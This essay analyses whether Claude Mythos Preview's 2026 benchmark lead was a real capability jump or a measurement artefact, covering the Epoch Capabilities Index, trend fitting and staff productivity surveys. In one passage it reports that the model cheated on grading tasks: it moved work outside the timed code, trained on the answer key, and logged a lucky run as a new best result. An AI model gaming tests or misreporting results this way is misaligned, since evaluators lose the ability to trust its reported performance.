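# Are capability gaps between frontier AI models real jumps or products of the tests? The evidence from agentic time horizons

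## Capability gaps, trends and jumps

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them, and each releases a new one every few months. A new model usually scores slightly higher than its predecessors on the tests researchers use to compare them. Occasionally one scores much higher, and people disagree about whether the technology has advanced unusually far or the tests exaggerate an ordinary advance. The best documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Because the model was skilled at breaking into software, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

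Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and risks, described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* based the claim in its title on Anthropic's chart of its own models. About four weeks after the announcement, another essay, *How good is Mythos?*, agreed from the same chart that the model was five to seven months above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models. But it estimated a lead of only one or two months when the comparison included models from all laboratories, with enough uncertainty that Mythos Preview might have been on trend.

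### Two different questions

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing capability gaps with jumps. A capability gap is the difference between two laboratories' best models on the same date, and two scores are enough to measure it. A jump occurs when a model scores above the trend set by earlier models, whatever the cause. Measuring a jump requires a history of scores and a decision about how to extend the trend.

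On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores them at 154.98 and 156.22 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score per model. The gap is 1.24 points in OpenAI's favour, but these two scores alone are not enough to tell whether either model was a jump in capability.

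A model can also be a jump without taking the lead. A laboratory that has fallen behind can rise far above its own past trend and only draw level with its rivals, and two laboratories can jump in the same month and end up tied. This matters for Mythos Preview because people often cited its near-ties with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence that it was nothing special. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis of cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 was itself two to three months above trend.

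The choice of trend also matters. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the right comparison is within the Claude family. *How good is Mythos?* held that only a comparison with other laboratories' models can show a real acceleration. A trend through one laboratory's models can show that the laboratory sped up, but this can happen without the frontier moving faster than before. We can test for a faster frontier by using the best models of all laboratories instead.

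### Level shifts and slope changes

Progress after a jump can also take different paths. Suppose models gain one point a month, and a new model arrives five points above the trend line. If later models gain one point a month from the new height, the jump was a level shift, and progress stays five months ahead of the old line. If they gain two points a month, the jump was the start of a slope change, and a year later they are seventeen points above the old line. If the next model lands back on the old line, the high score was an outlier. These three cases can't be distinguished on release day. Anthropic acknowledged this in the system card, where it reported a steeper slope up to Mythos Preview but said it did not know whether the trend would continue.

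AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, devised a way to measure such jumps before the present generation of models existed. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) searched the history of ships, bridges, explosives, superconductors and other technologies for discontinuities, or sudden advances. It measured each one by how many years early it arrived, given the previous rate of progress. In its worked example, a technology stands at 600 units and gains two units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

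The group called discontinuities of ten to a hundred years moderate and longer ones large. It found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain them, so the share for technology in general should be lower. The disputed jump for Mythos Preview is small on this scale, with published estimates in months. Even AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, fell short of ten years when AI Impacts measured it against the previous two years of competition results. A jump of months attracts attention in AI because progress is ordinarily so fast.

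The historical cases also differ in what followed the jump. A superconducting material discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the previous trend, and the record temperature then rose faster, by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. The steamship Great Eastern, by contrast, is an isolated outlier on the graph, at about five times the weight of any earlier ship (Grace, 2020).

How unusual the Great Eastern's size was depends on the curve fitted to earlier ships. AI Impacts calculated that the ship came around 400 years early if ship size was growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if it was growing hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. Nobody disputes the ship's size, but a jump is always measured against an extrapolation, and choosing that extrapolation requires judgment.

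### What a test can register

Capability scores come from benchmarks. Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), describe a benchmark as a set of data and a metric that a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and adopts for comparing methods. The weak point is the assumption that the benchmark represents that task or ability. A later review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), lists comparing models and tracking progress over time among the common uses of benchmarks. A benchmark may serve one use well and the other badly.

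Any set of benchmarks covers only some skills and some levels of difficulty. Gaps in the skills covered are easy to overlook. For example, cybersecurity benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Finding unknown weaknesses in source code is a separate skill, and in June 2026 Epoch AI could not find a benchmark for it on which the best models still had room to improve.

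A test can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Two models of very different ability will both score zero on a test that is far too hard for them. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. This maximum is the highest score anyone can fairly reach, which can be well below 100% if the test has faulty questions or vague instructions.

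CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program through a particular known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* regarded the benchmark as unsaturated and treated it as the strongest evidence against a large jump in cyber skills. Epoch AI later judged that about 5% of the flaws were not described specifically enough. It also suspected that the benchmark was effectively saturated, because the instructions do not make clear that only a crash through the specified flaw counts. If Epoch AI is right, the two models may differ greatly in ability and still score almost the same, so the similar scores are weak evidence for or against a large jump.

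### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

One answer to saturation is to join many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. They borrowed the idea from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale. In its usual form, the theory gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as a function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues put AI models in the place of people and whole benchmarks in the place of questions:

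score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. With a slope of 1, models one, two, three and four units above the benchmark's difficulty score about 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first unit of extra capability therefore adds about 23 percentage points to the score, while the fourth adds about three.

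A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores on record. For the paper Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible pairings. The empty four fifths do little harm, because the formula also works backwards. Once other models' results have pinned down a benchmark's difficulty and slope, a score of p on it implies a capability of

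C_m = D_b + (1 / α_b) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Each benchmark a model has been tested on gives one such estimate, and the model's fitted capability is the value that agrees best with all of them. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they share few benchmarks, much as two students who sat different exams can be compared if enough other students sat both. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's public list gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, which are evidently the fixed points of the scale.

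Working backwards from benchmark results to capability also explains why the capability score becomes uncertain for a very able model. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an increase from 50% to 51% raises the implied capability by 0.04 units, while an increase from 97% to 98% raises it by 0.42 units, about ten times as much. A couple of mislabelled questions or a lucky run therefore makes little difference in the middle of the curve but can shift the estimate considerably when a model is near a perfect score. A precise estimate requires benchmarks whose difficulty roughly matches the model's capability, and new models tend to be released before such benchmarks exist.

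A commenter in the LessWrong thread *claude mythos preview system card* converted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified into the length of task that a model can handle. Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% converted to 6 hours, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% converted to 34.4 hours. The commenter had not published the conversion method until then because, without knowing the benchmark's true ceiling, the results "could really be anything".

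Anthropic computes its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. Its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Opus 4.6, for example, scores about 155 on the public index and about 152.5 on Anthropic's. Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos Preview's error bars were wide because most of the benchmarks were below the model's level. It obtained the error bars by repeating the calculation 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They therefore measure how much the score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how much it would change with benchmarks chosen by somebody else. Anthropic named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

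Ho and colleagues acknowledge a deeper simplification in their method, which treats ability as a single number. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models scored higher than expected from their general capability, and on GeoBench, which involves images, they scored lower. A laboratory that concentrates on code will look stronger on an index full of coding tests. If a model improves enormously in one skill, the index will show a moderate rise in general capability, and a reader cannot distinguish the two from the single figure.

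### From points to months

Points on an arbitrary scale mean little to most people, so analysts convert them into time. They calculate how many months a model is ahead of trend by dividing its points above the trend line on its release date by the points the line gains each month.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos announcement and conceded that it did not match the unreleased model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). With the release, Anthropic also published the figures needed to convert Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend from points into months. The trend line through Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 AECI points a year, or 1.13 points a month. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, which equals about 5.1 months of progress at that rate.

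This also explains the claim of "eight months in two". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads a rise of about eight points off Anthropic's chart, from roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 to roughly 161 for Mythos Preview. At 13.6 points a year, eight points are about seven months of progress. Only two months passed between the models, so Mythos Preview arrived five months early, which agrees with the 5.1. Progress since the last model sounds more impressive than distance above the trend because it includes the time that passed between the models. The title's figure of more than eight months comes from the steepest slope Anthropic fitted to its chart, and the essay notes that the points on the chart imply less.

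The result depends on the slope of the earlier line and on the date assigned to each model. Anthropic's own fits in April gave that line a slope of 15.5 to 15.7 points a year, and at 15.7 a distance of 5.8 points would equal 4.4 months. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the trend uses the day each earlier model became generally available, whereas Mythos Preview had only an announcement date. Each month added to that date shortens the model's lead by a month. One could also argue for an earlier date, because Anthropic was using an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, although that version may have been weaker.

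Uncertainty in the scores is larger than either of these. The best models on the public index have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, an ordinary frontier model, runs from 153.70 to 159.65. That range equals about five months of progress at that pace and is about as wide as the whole jump in dispute. The models took many of the same tests, so the errors in their scores probably cancel in part, and comparisons between models should be somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest.

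### The versions of Mythos Preview

Some of the confusion arose simply because people were testing different models under one name. A laboratory saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint can be considerably more capable than an earlier one.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February | Anthropic opens a first early version of Mythos Preview to its staff |
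| March | METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluates an early checkpoint |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives the April checkpoint to its partners |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |

In its June analysis, Epoch AI separated the early checkpoint from the April one. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, and the April one was much stronger. As Epoch AI put it, those who had reported a tie were therefore not necessarily wrong. Their results were for a version that the partners never used. A figure for "Mythos Preview" is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

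### The competing explanations

Four explanations are possible, and more than one can be true. Mythos Preview may have been a step change, meaning a real, broad jump in capability. If so, it should score above trend across many skills, including on tests that Anthropic did not choose, and its advantage should remain when every model gets the same tools and the same amount of text to work with.

Anthropic may instead have been catching up. If its earlier models trailed the all-laboratory trend on the abilities that the index measures, a steep rise on its own chart would have brought it roughly to where the best models were expected to be. The estimate of one to two months in *How good is Mythos?* fits this reading.

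A narrow gain would put a model far above trend in a few skills and near trend in the rest. Epoch AI put the April checkpoint about seven months ahead of trend on an index made only of cyber benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that general ability was only one or two months ahead of trend, measured against the models of all laboratories.

Differences in test conditions could create an apparent gap between equally capable models or hide a real one. A model may score higher because it had a larger token budget, better tools or more attempts at each task.

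Some observers are more sceptical, arguing that present tests are not enough to decide between these explanations because too few of them are hard enough. Much of that argument concerns METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. Ho and colleagues found that, among earlier models, their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this measure. But a time horizon is estimated from a set of tasks, just as the index is estimated from a set of benchmarks. If a model can do nearly all of the longest tasks, its ability could exceed them by a little or a lot.

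## The case for a real step change

The strongest argument that Mythos Preview was a step change begins with Anthropic's own index, the AECI. Anthropic builds this score from hundreds of tests, so one unusual skill should not move it much, and a model far above trend has probably improved in many ways at once. Anthropic's best models had also kept close to one straight line since Claude 3 Opus in 2024, which makes a departure easier to see. Further support comes from results on research tasks, including one that outsiders designed, and from a plausible account of what caused the gain.

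### The slope-ratio test

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a test for changes in the pace of progress, adapted from a procedure proposed by Ho and colleagues. The test starts with a table of scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. The models come mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Anthropic fits the item response model to the whole table at once so that models from all companies share a scale. A model that can run with or without written-out reasoning, or at several levels of effort, appears once for each setting.

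Anthropic uses other companies' models only to help set the scale. For each of its own models, it keeps only the highest-scoring setting. It then discards every model that did not beat all of its predecessors, which leaves a short series of record-setting models and their release dates.

Next, Anthropic chooses a breakpoint in the series. It fits one straight line to the models before the breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. Anthropic tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

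*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two extremes. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

A single unusual model can produce a spread like this. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and each scores two points higher than the last until one scores eight points higher. Over the last step alone, the pace is four times the old one. Over the last two steps, the gain is ten points in four months, or 2.5 times the old pace. Over the last three, it is twelve points in six months, or twice the old pace. Anthropic's three ratios are therefore best read as three descriptions of the same event. They can't show whether that event was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress.

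The highest ratio probably overstates the rise. At 67.4 points a year, scores would rise about 11 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the chart shows a gain of about eight. This is possibly because the later line starts from the end of the earlier line instead of from Opus 4.6's own score.

Ho and colleagues tested their version of the procedure on simulated data and counted a ratio above 2 as an acceleration. When the simulated models had not accelerated, the procedure still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. These rates don't apply exactly to Anthropic's test, because Ho and colleagues let the computer find the breakpoint while Anthropic chose its own. But they show how easily two fitted lines can suggest an acceleration that didn't happen.

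A ratio below 2 can also reflect a real acceleration. In actual data from the best models across all companies, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold. An earlier analysis of time horizons had found an acceleration of similar size in the same year.

### What Anthropic's checks can rule out

Anthropic tested the result in several ways, including by refitting on random 80% samples of the benchmarks to see whether a few of them were responsible for the score. If Mythos Preview owed its position to five exceptional results, most samples would omit at least one of them and the score would fall.

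Random samples protect less well against groups of similar tests. If the collection contains ten nearly identical coding benchmarks, a random sample keeps about eight of them, and coding counts for almost as much as before. Anthropic therefore also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. A jump that depended on a single family would disappear without that family.

A new model might also seem to break the trend because its score has not settled, while those of older models have. If scores start too high and fall as harder benchmarks appear and more models are tested on them, every new model would look like a break on its release day. To test for this, Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available at the time. If earlier models had not looked like breaks when they were new, Mythos Preview's departure from the trend would be unusual.

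Anthropic published no figures from these last two checks. It described the ratio as relatively stable when it removed benchmark families and models, but wrote in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and the method. Both statements can be true if the bend always appears but its size changes. That would be good evidence that a jump happened, but not for any particular estimate of its size.

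### Results on research tasks

Anthropic also has a set of automated AI research tasks, which it originally used to rule out dangerous abilities, since a model that failed them could not be close to automating AI research. Recent models pass nearly all of the tasks, so Anthropic can no longer use them to rule out those abilities, but some can still distinguish one model from the next.

| Task and measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
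|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation (making a core calculation run faster): best speedup | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Time series forecasting: error, lower is better | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Training a small language model faster: average speedup | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Training a four-legged robot: highest score | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| Writing a compiler: complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
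| A further internal suite: overall score | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, three of the six results got worse and two barely improved. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, all six improved, most by a wide margin. Under the standard harness, Mythos Preview was also the only one of the three models to pass thresholds that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work, on kernel optimisation and forecasting. The tasks differ considerably, so this is the pattern we would expect from a step change, at least within AI research.

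Two of the rows are weaker evidence than they look. Opus 4.6 reached a 427× speedup on kernel optimisation when Anthropic gave it an experimental harness, which is higher than Mythos Preview's score with the standard harness. On this task, better software around the older model improved the score at least as much as switching to the new model did.

The speedup on language model training had already doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic later found that the measured speedup depended partly on which processor each run used. In June 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic published new results on identical hardware: 16.5× for Opus 4.5, 30.8× for Opus 4.6 and 60.8× for Mythos Preview. The speedup nearly doubled twice in a row, which suggests rapid, steady progress more than a sudden jump.

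Mythos Preview also found two ways of cheating that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the training task, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the answers used for grading and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the trials its checks had flagged, and people reviewed every top-scoring trial, so the published scores should not include these tricks. Anthropic also reran Opus 4.6 after finding that a bug had limited how much text the model could use.

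Better evidence comes from an outside group that gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem. The researchers who had solved the problem knew of five key insights, which a model could not have memorised from its training data because the work was unpublished. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated, based on a simplified version of the task, that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement what Mythos Preview found.

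The testers called the model a significant step up in usefulness for real research. They thought the result probably understated its ability, because slow experiments and limited time allowed it only a few attempts. But the comparison is based on two extra insights on one problem, and the testers noted that the problem suited AI unusually well, with a clear goal and quick feedback. They also found that the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

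Anthropic saw similar behaviour in its own work. After one optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, mostly with identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result. A model can evidently improve greatly at research engineering while its scientific judgment remains poor.

Mythos Preview's improvement extended beyond code and AI research to biology, though it may have been smaller there. In a challenge from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, models studied a small set of measurements on RNA sequences, predicted how other sequences would function and designed new ones. Dyno had given the same challenge to skilled people in the field and had never published the data. Mythos Preview's average was in the top quarter of human results for both prediction and design, but it did not beat the best person at either. Anthropic called the gain over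 Opus 4.6 moderate. The most dramatic results were in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview wrote working attacks far more often than Opus 4.6.

### What might have caused the jump

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers but did not explain what the advances were, because it regards the details as sensitive. It shared more with some external reviewers, but the public has little evidence for this cause beyond Anthropic's statement.

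The other proposed cause is size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus models, and gives this an 85% probability. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz also attributed the above-trend result to Mythos Preview's extra size, because Opus 4.7, released days later, was almost exactly on the old trend line.

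Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. As a rough guide, their central estimate implies that a model would need about four times the training compute expected for its date to be five months above trend, if nothing else changed. The estimates for individual families range from three to seven times.

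It is unclear whether Anthropic used that much extra compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from Anthropic's overall compute supply that training Mythos Preview took around 10^27 arithmetic operations. According to the essay, this is roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-term trend for training compute. The model could still have been unusually large for Anthropic, which is the relevant comparison for a jump on Anthropic's own chart.

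The proposed causes would affect the trend differently. A one-off increase in model size should produce a level shift, because later models of the same size would keep the advantage but improve at the old pace. Smaller models could still fall on the old trend line. A single research discovery should also produce a level shift if later models inherit it. Human research would change the slope only if discoveries kept arriving faster than before.

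Of the possible causes, AI assistance would most naturally produce a lasting change in slope, because each model would help researchers build the next one sooner and the gains would compound. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not fit this pattern, describing it as on the old trend line, shifted upwards by the Mythos Preview jump.

### Did AI assistance cause it?

Anthropic had reason to investigate this because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. A two- to fourfold bend in its own chart could look like that kind of acceleration. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

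Anthropic based part of its evidence on interviews with the people who had made the advances, who it said had received no significant help from the AI models available at the time. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had only followed up positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

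Anthropic also argued that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI assistance behind it would have come from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would only become visible in its successors. This is true but not very reassuring because, as Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. The argument also has no bearing on whether AI assistance caused the bend.

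The most contested part of Anthropic's reasoning concerns productivity. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4×. It argued that this gain would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain of roughly 40×, about ten times what staff reported.

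Greenblatt thought this estimate was far too high if "four times more productive" has its most straightforward meaning. On that meaning, AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking, writing and meetings. He set out a simple model of how this would affect progress:

pace of AI progress = (2/3) × L^0.55 × K^0.45 + 1/3

Here L is how many times faster the staff work and K is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. The exponents show how much research depends on each. The fractions reflect his view that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and the rest from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect.

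If the staff work four times faster with the same computing power, L is 4 and K is 1. Research on methods then goes about 2.15 times faster, and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times faster. To double the pace of progress, the staff would have to work about 5.3 times faster, which is far below Anthropic's figure of 40.

Greenblatt was unsure about the exponents and considered a labour exponent as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible. With that value, the same formula requires a speedup of about 21× to double the pace, which is much closer to Anthropic's figure but still only about half of it. He allowed that Anthropic might have meant, more loosely, that its survey would have to show a speedup of about 40× before progress really doubled.

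A looser meaning is likely, because the survey was too informal to measure anything precisely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes it as an optional Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff chose from fixed options, and the question gave 1.25× as an example, which could have influenced their answers. Anthropic cautioned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions, especially as staff had moved to different kinds of work since models became more capable.

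People might also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR thought this might be because its staff knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had sped them up. It also looked at some respondents' public output and found tentative signs that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

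Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times faster. In his formula, this raises the pace of progress by only about 18%, so a company would need more than two years to get five months ahead of its old trend. Even with a true fourfold speedup, it would need about seven months. Anthropic's staff had had Mythos Preview for only six weeks when the company announced it, and the models they used before were weaker. AI assistance was therefore probably not the main cause of the jump, whichever side is right about the survey. The survey matters more for predicting how quickly later models will improve.

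### Where the case is weakest

Anthropic's trend line up to Opus 4.6 is based on only eight models, and Mythos Preview is a single point above it. Anthropic argued that the earlier models had followed the line steadily enough for a real departure to stand out. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a jump at one model, not a faster trend.

There were also few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain. When Anthropic recalculated the index in June, the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The model was about 5.8 points above the old trend line, so the line was at roughly 153 when the model was announced. Even the bottom of the interval is about three points above that. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, the interval is a lead of roughly three to nine months. This calculation mixes figures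 from two versions of the index and ignores uncertainty in the line itself, so the true range is wider. It still suggests that a shortage of hard benchmarks is unlikely to explain the whole jump.

Anthropic's choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem, because none of its checks can correct for it. Anthropic used the tests it regularly tracks, and conceded that this is a form of selection. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* acknowledges that a company tends to track the skills it's trying to improve, which could inflate its models' gains on its own index.

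The method can amplify this effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. A company with many internal tests of related skills could therefore unintentionally give those skills a large share of the index.

This criticism only partly applies to the machine learning problem and the RNA challenge, because outsiders designed them. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on both, which makes it hard to argue that the improvement existed only on Anthropic's own tests. But these are only two tasks, and the gain on one was moderate. There is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Anthropic's earlier models had led people to expect, and that it improved at several kinds of work. The size of the improvement depends heavily on Anthropic's choice of tests, and one attempt to convert the AECI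 scores to the public index produced a less impressive jump.

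## The case for catching up with the trend

In April 2026 Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, converted Anthropic's scores to the scale of the public ECI so that Claude models could appear on one chart with models from OpenAI and Google. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam concluded that Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's models but not the industry's, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's and this one was narrowly ahead.

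*How good is Mythos?* reached a similar conclusion in May with more detailed calculations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about large language models, took the same side. His *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, published the day after the announcement, called the model "incrementally better" than other recent ones. In May, his *Misplaced panic over AI progress* said it was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He based this on Naam's chart and added no new measurement.

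In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam estimates that the loop in which AI helps improve AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists the lack of any acceleration in AI progress among Naam's reasons for doubting that such an explosion is happening. A jump across the whole industry in April would have counted against this larger argument, but one company catching up with its rivals would not.

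### How a laggard can bend its own trend

Suppose two companies each release a model every two months, and both improve by one point a month. The second company stays four points behind the first until one of its models catches up.

| Month | Leader | Laggard | Best score in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| March | 102 | 98 | 102 |
| May | 104 | 100 | 104 |
| July | 106 | 106 | 106 |

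The laggard gained two points with each release until July, when it gained six. That tripled its pace and put its July model four months ahead of its old trend. But the industry's best score rose by two points every time, including in July. If the laggard's July model had scored 108, it would have been six months ahead of the company's own trend and two months ahead of the industry's.

Anthropic seems to have been behind for some time. Epoch AI keeps a list of record-setting reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI made four of the first five, which run from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro the following year, and Google DeepMind made the other. The best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among other models, so a company that was slow to adopt the method would have fallen behind quickly.

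### Three estimates on the public index

Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos Preview when Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. *How good is Mythos?* therefore estimated the model's score in three ways.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the all-laboratory trend | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
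| Benchmarks shared by the ECI and the system card | 160.35 | about 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| A revised set of benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The first estimate of Mythos Preview's capability used Epoch AI's public code and the scores Anthropic had published on benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. The second replaced the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of coding problems, and added a few good tests that the index leaves out.

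The third estimate uses models' scores on the two indices instead of individual benchmarks. The author took the models that have a score on both and fitted a straight line to those pairs by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The line gives the public score that corresponds to Mythos Preview's AECI. The range comes from Anthropic's error bars, which the author measured off the published chart.

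Two of the three ranges include the possibility that Mythos Preview was on trend or slightly below it. None reaches five months, the low end of the five to seven months estimated from Anthropic's own chart in the same essay. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, a model one or two months ahead of trend should have a time horizon about 18% to 38% longer than expected, while a model five months ahead should have one more than twice as long as expected.

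The first and third estimates are close although one uses published benchmark results and the other uses Anthropic's index, which is mildly reassuring, but both could still be off. Todd wasn't sure how the two indices differ, but his best guess was that progress in mathematics drives the upper end of the public one. Anthropic published no Mythos Preview results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. It reported 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition on which GPT-5.4 had already scored 95%, but scores that high provide little evidence about performance on harder mathematics. The first estimate may therefore lack the tests that would have mattered most, which could make it too high or too low.

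According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the index also moved to a Bayesian model in November, partly to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. The spring figures may not match scores from the new version.

### Why the choice of benchmarks matters

Mythos Preview's lead varied greatly between benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* put it ten months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Verified, three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro and 1.2 months ahead on HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, behind GPT-5.5 Pro's 90.1%.

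The ten-month figure is misleading because scores on SWE-bench Verified had barely moved for almost a year. The trend line was nearly flat, and dividing any gain by a very small monthly slope gives a large number of months. On HLE, by contrast, scores had been climbing fast. Mythos Preview raised the best score without web search from 46.4% to 56.8%, but most of that rise was expected from the trend.

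SWE-bench Verified also has a more basic fault. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems in February 2026 and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. At least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, so a model should not fairly score above about 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which may mean that some of the answers were in its training data. This is a good reason to replace the benchmark. The second estimate, which uses a replacement, is more than a point higher than the first, although one might expect it to be lower.

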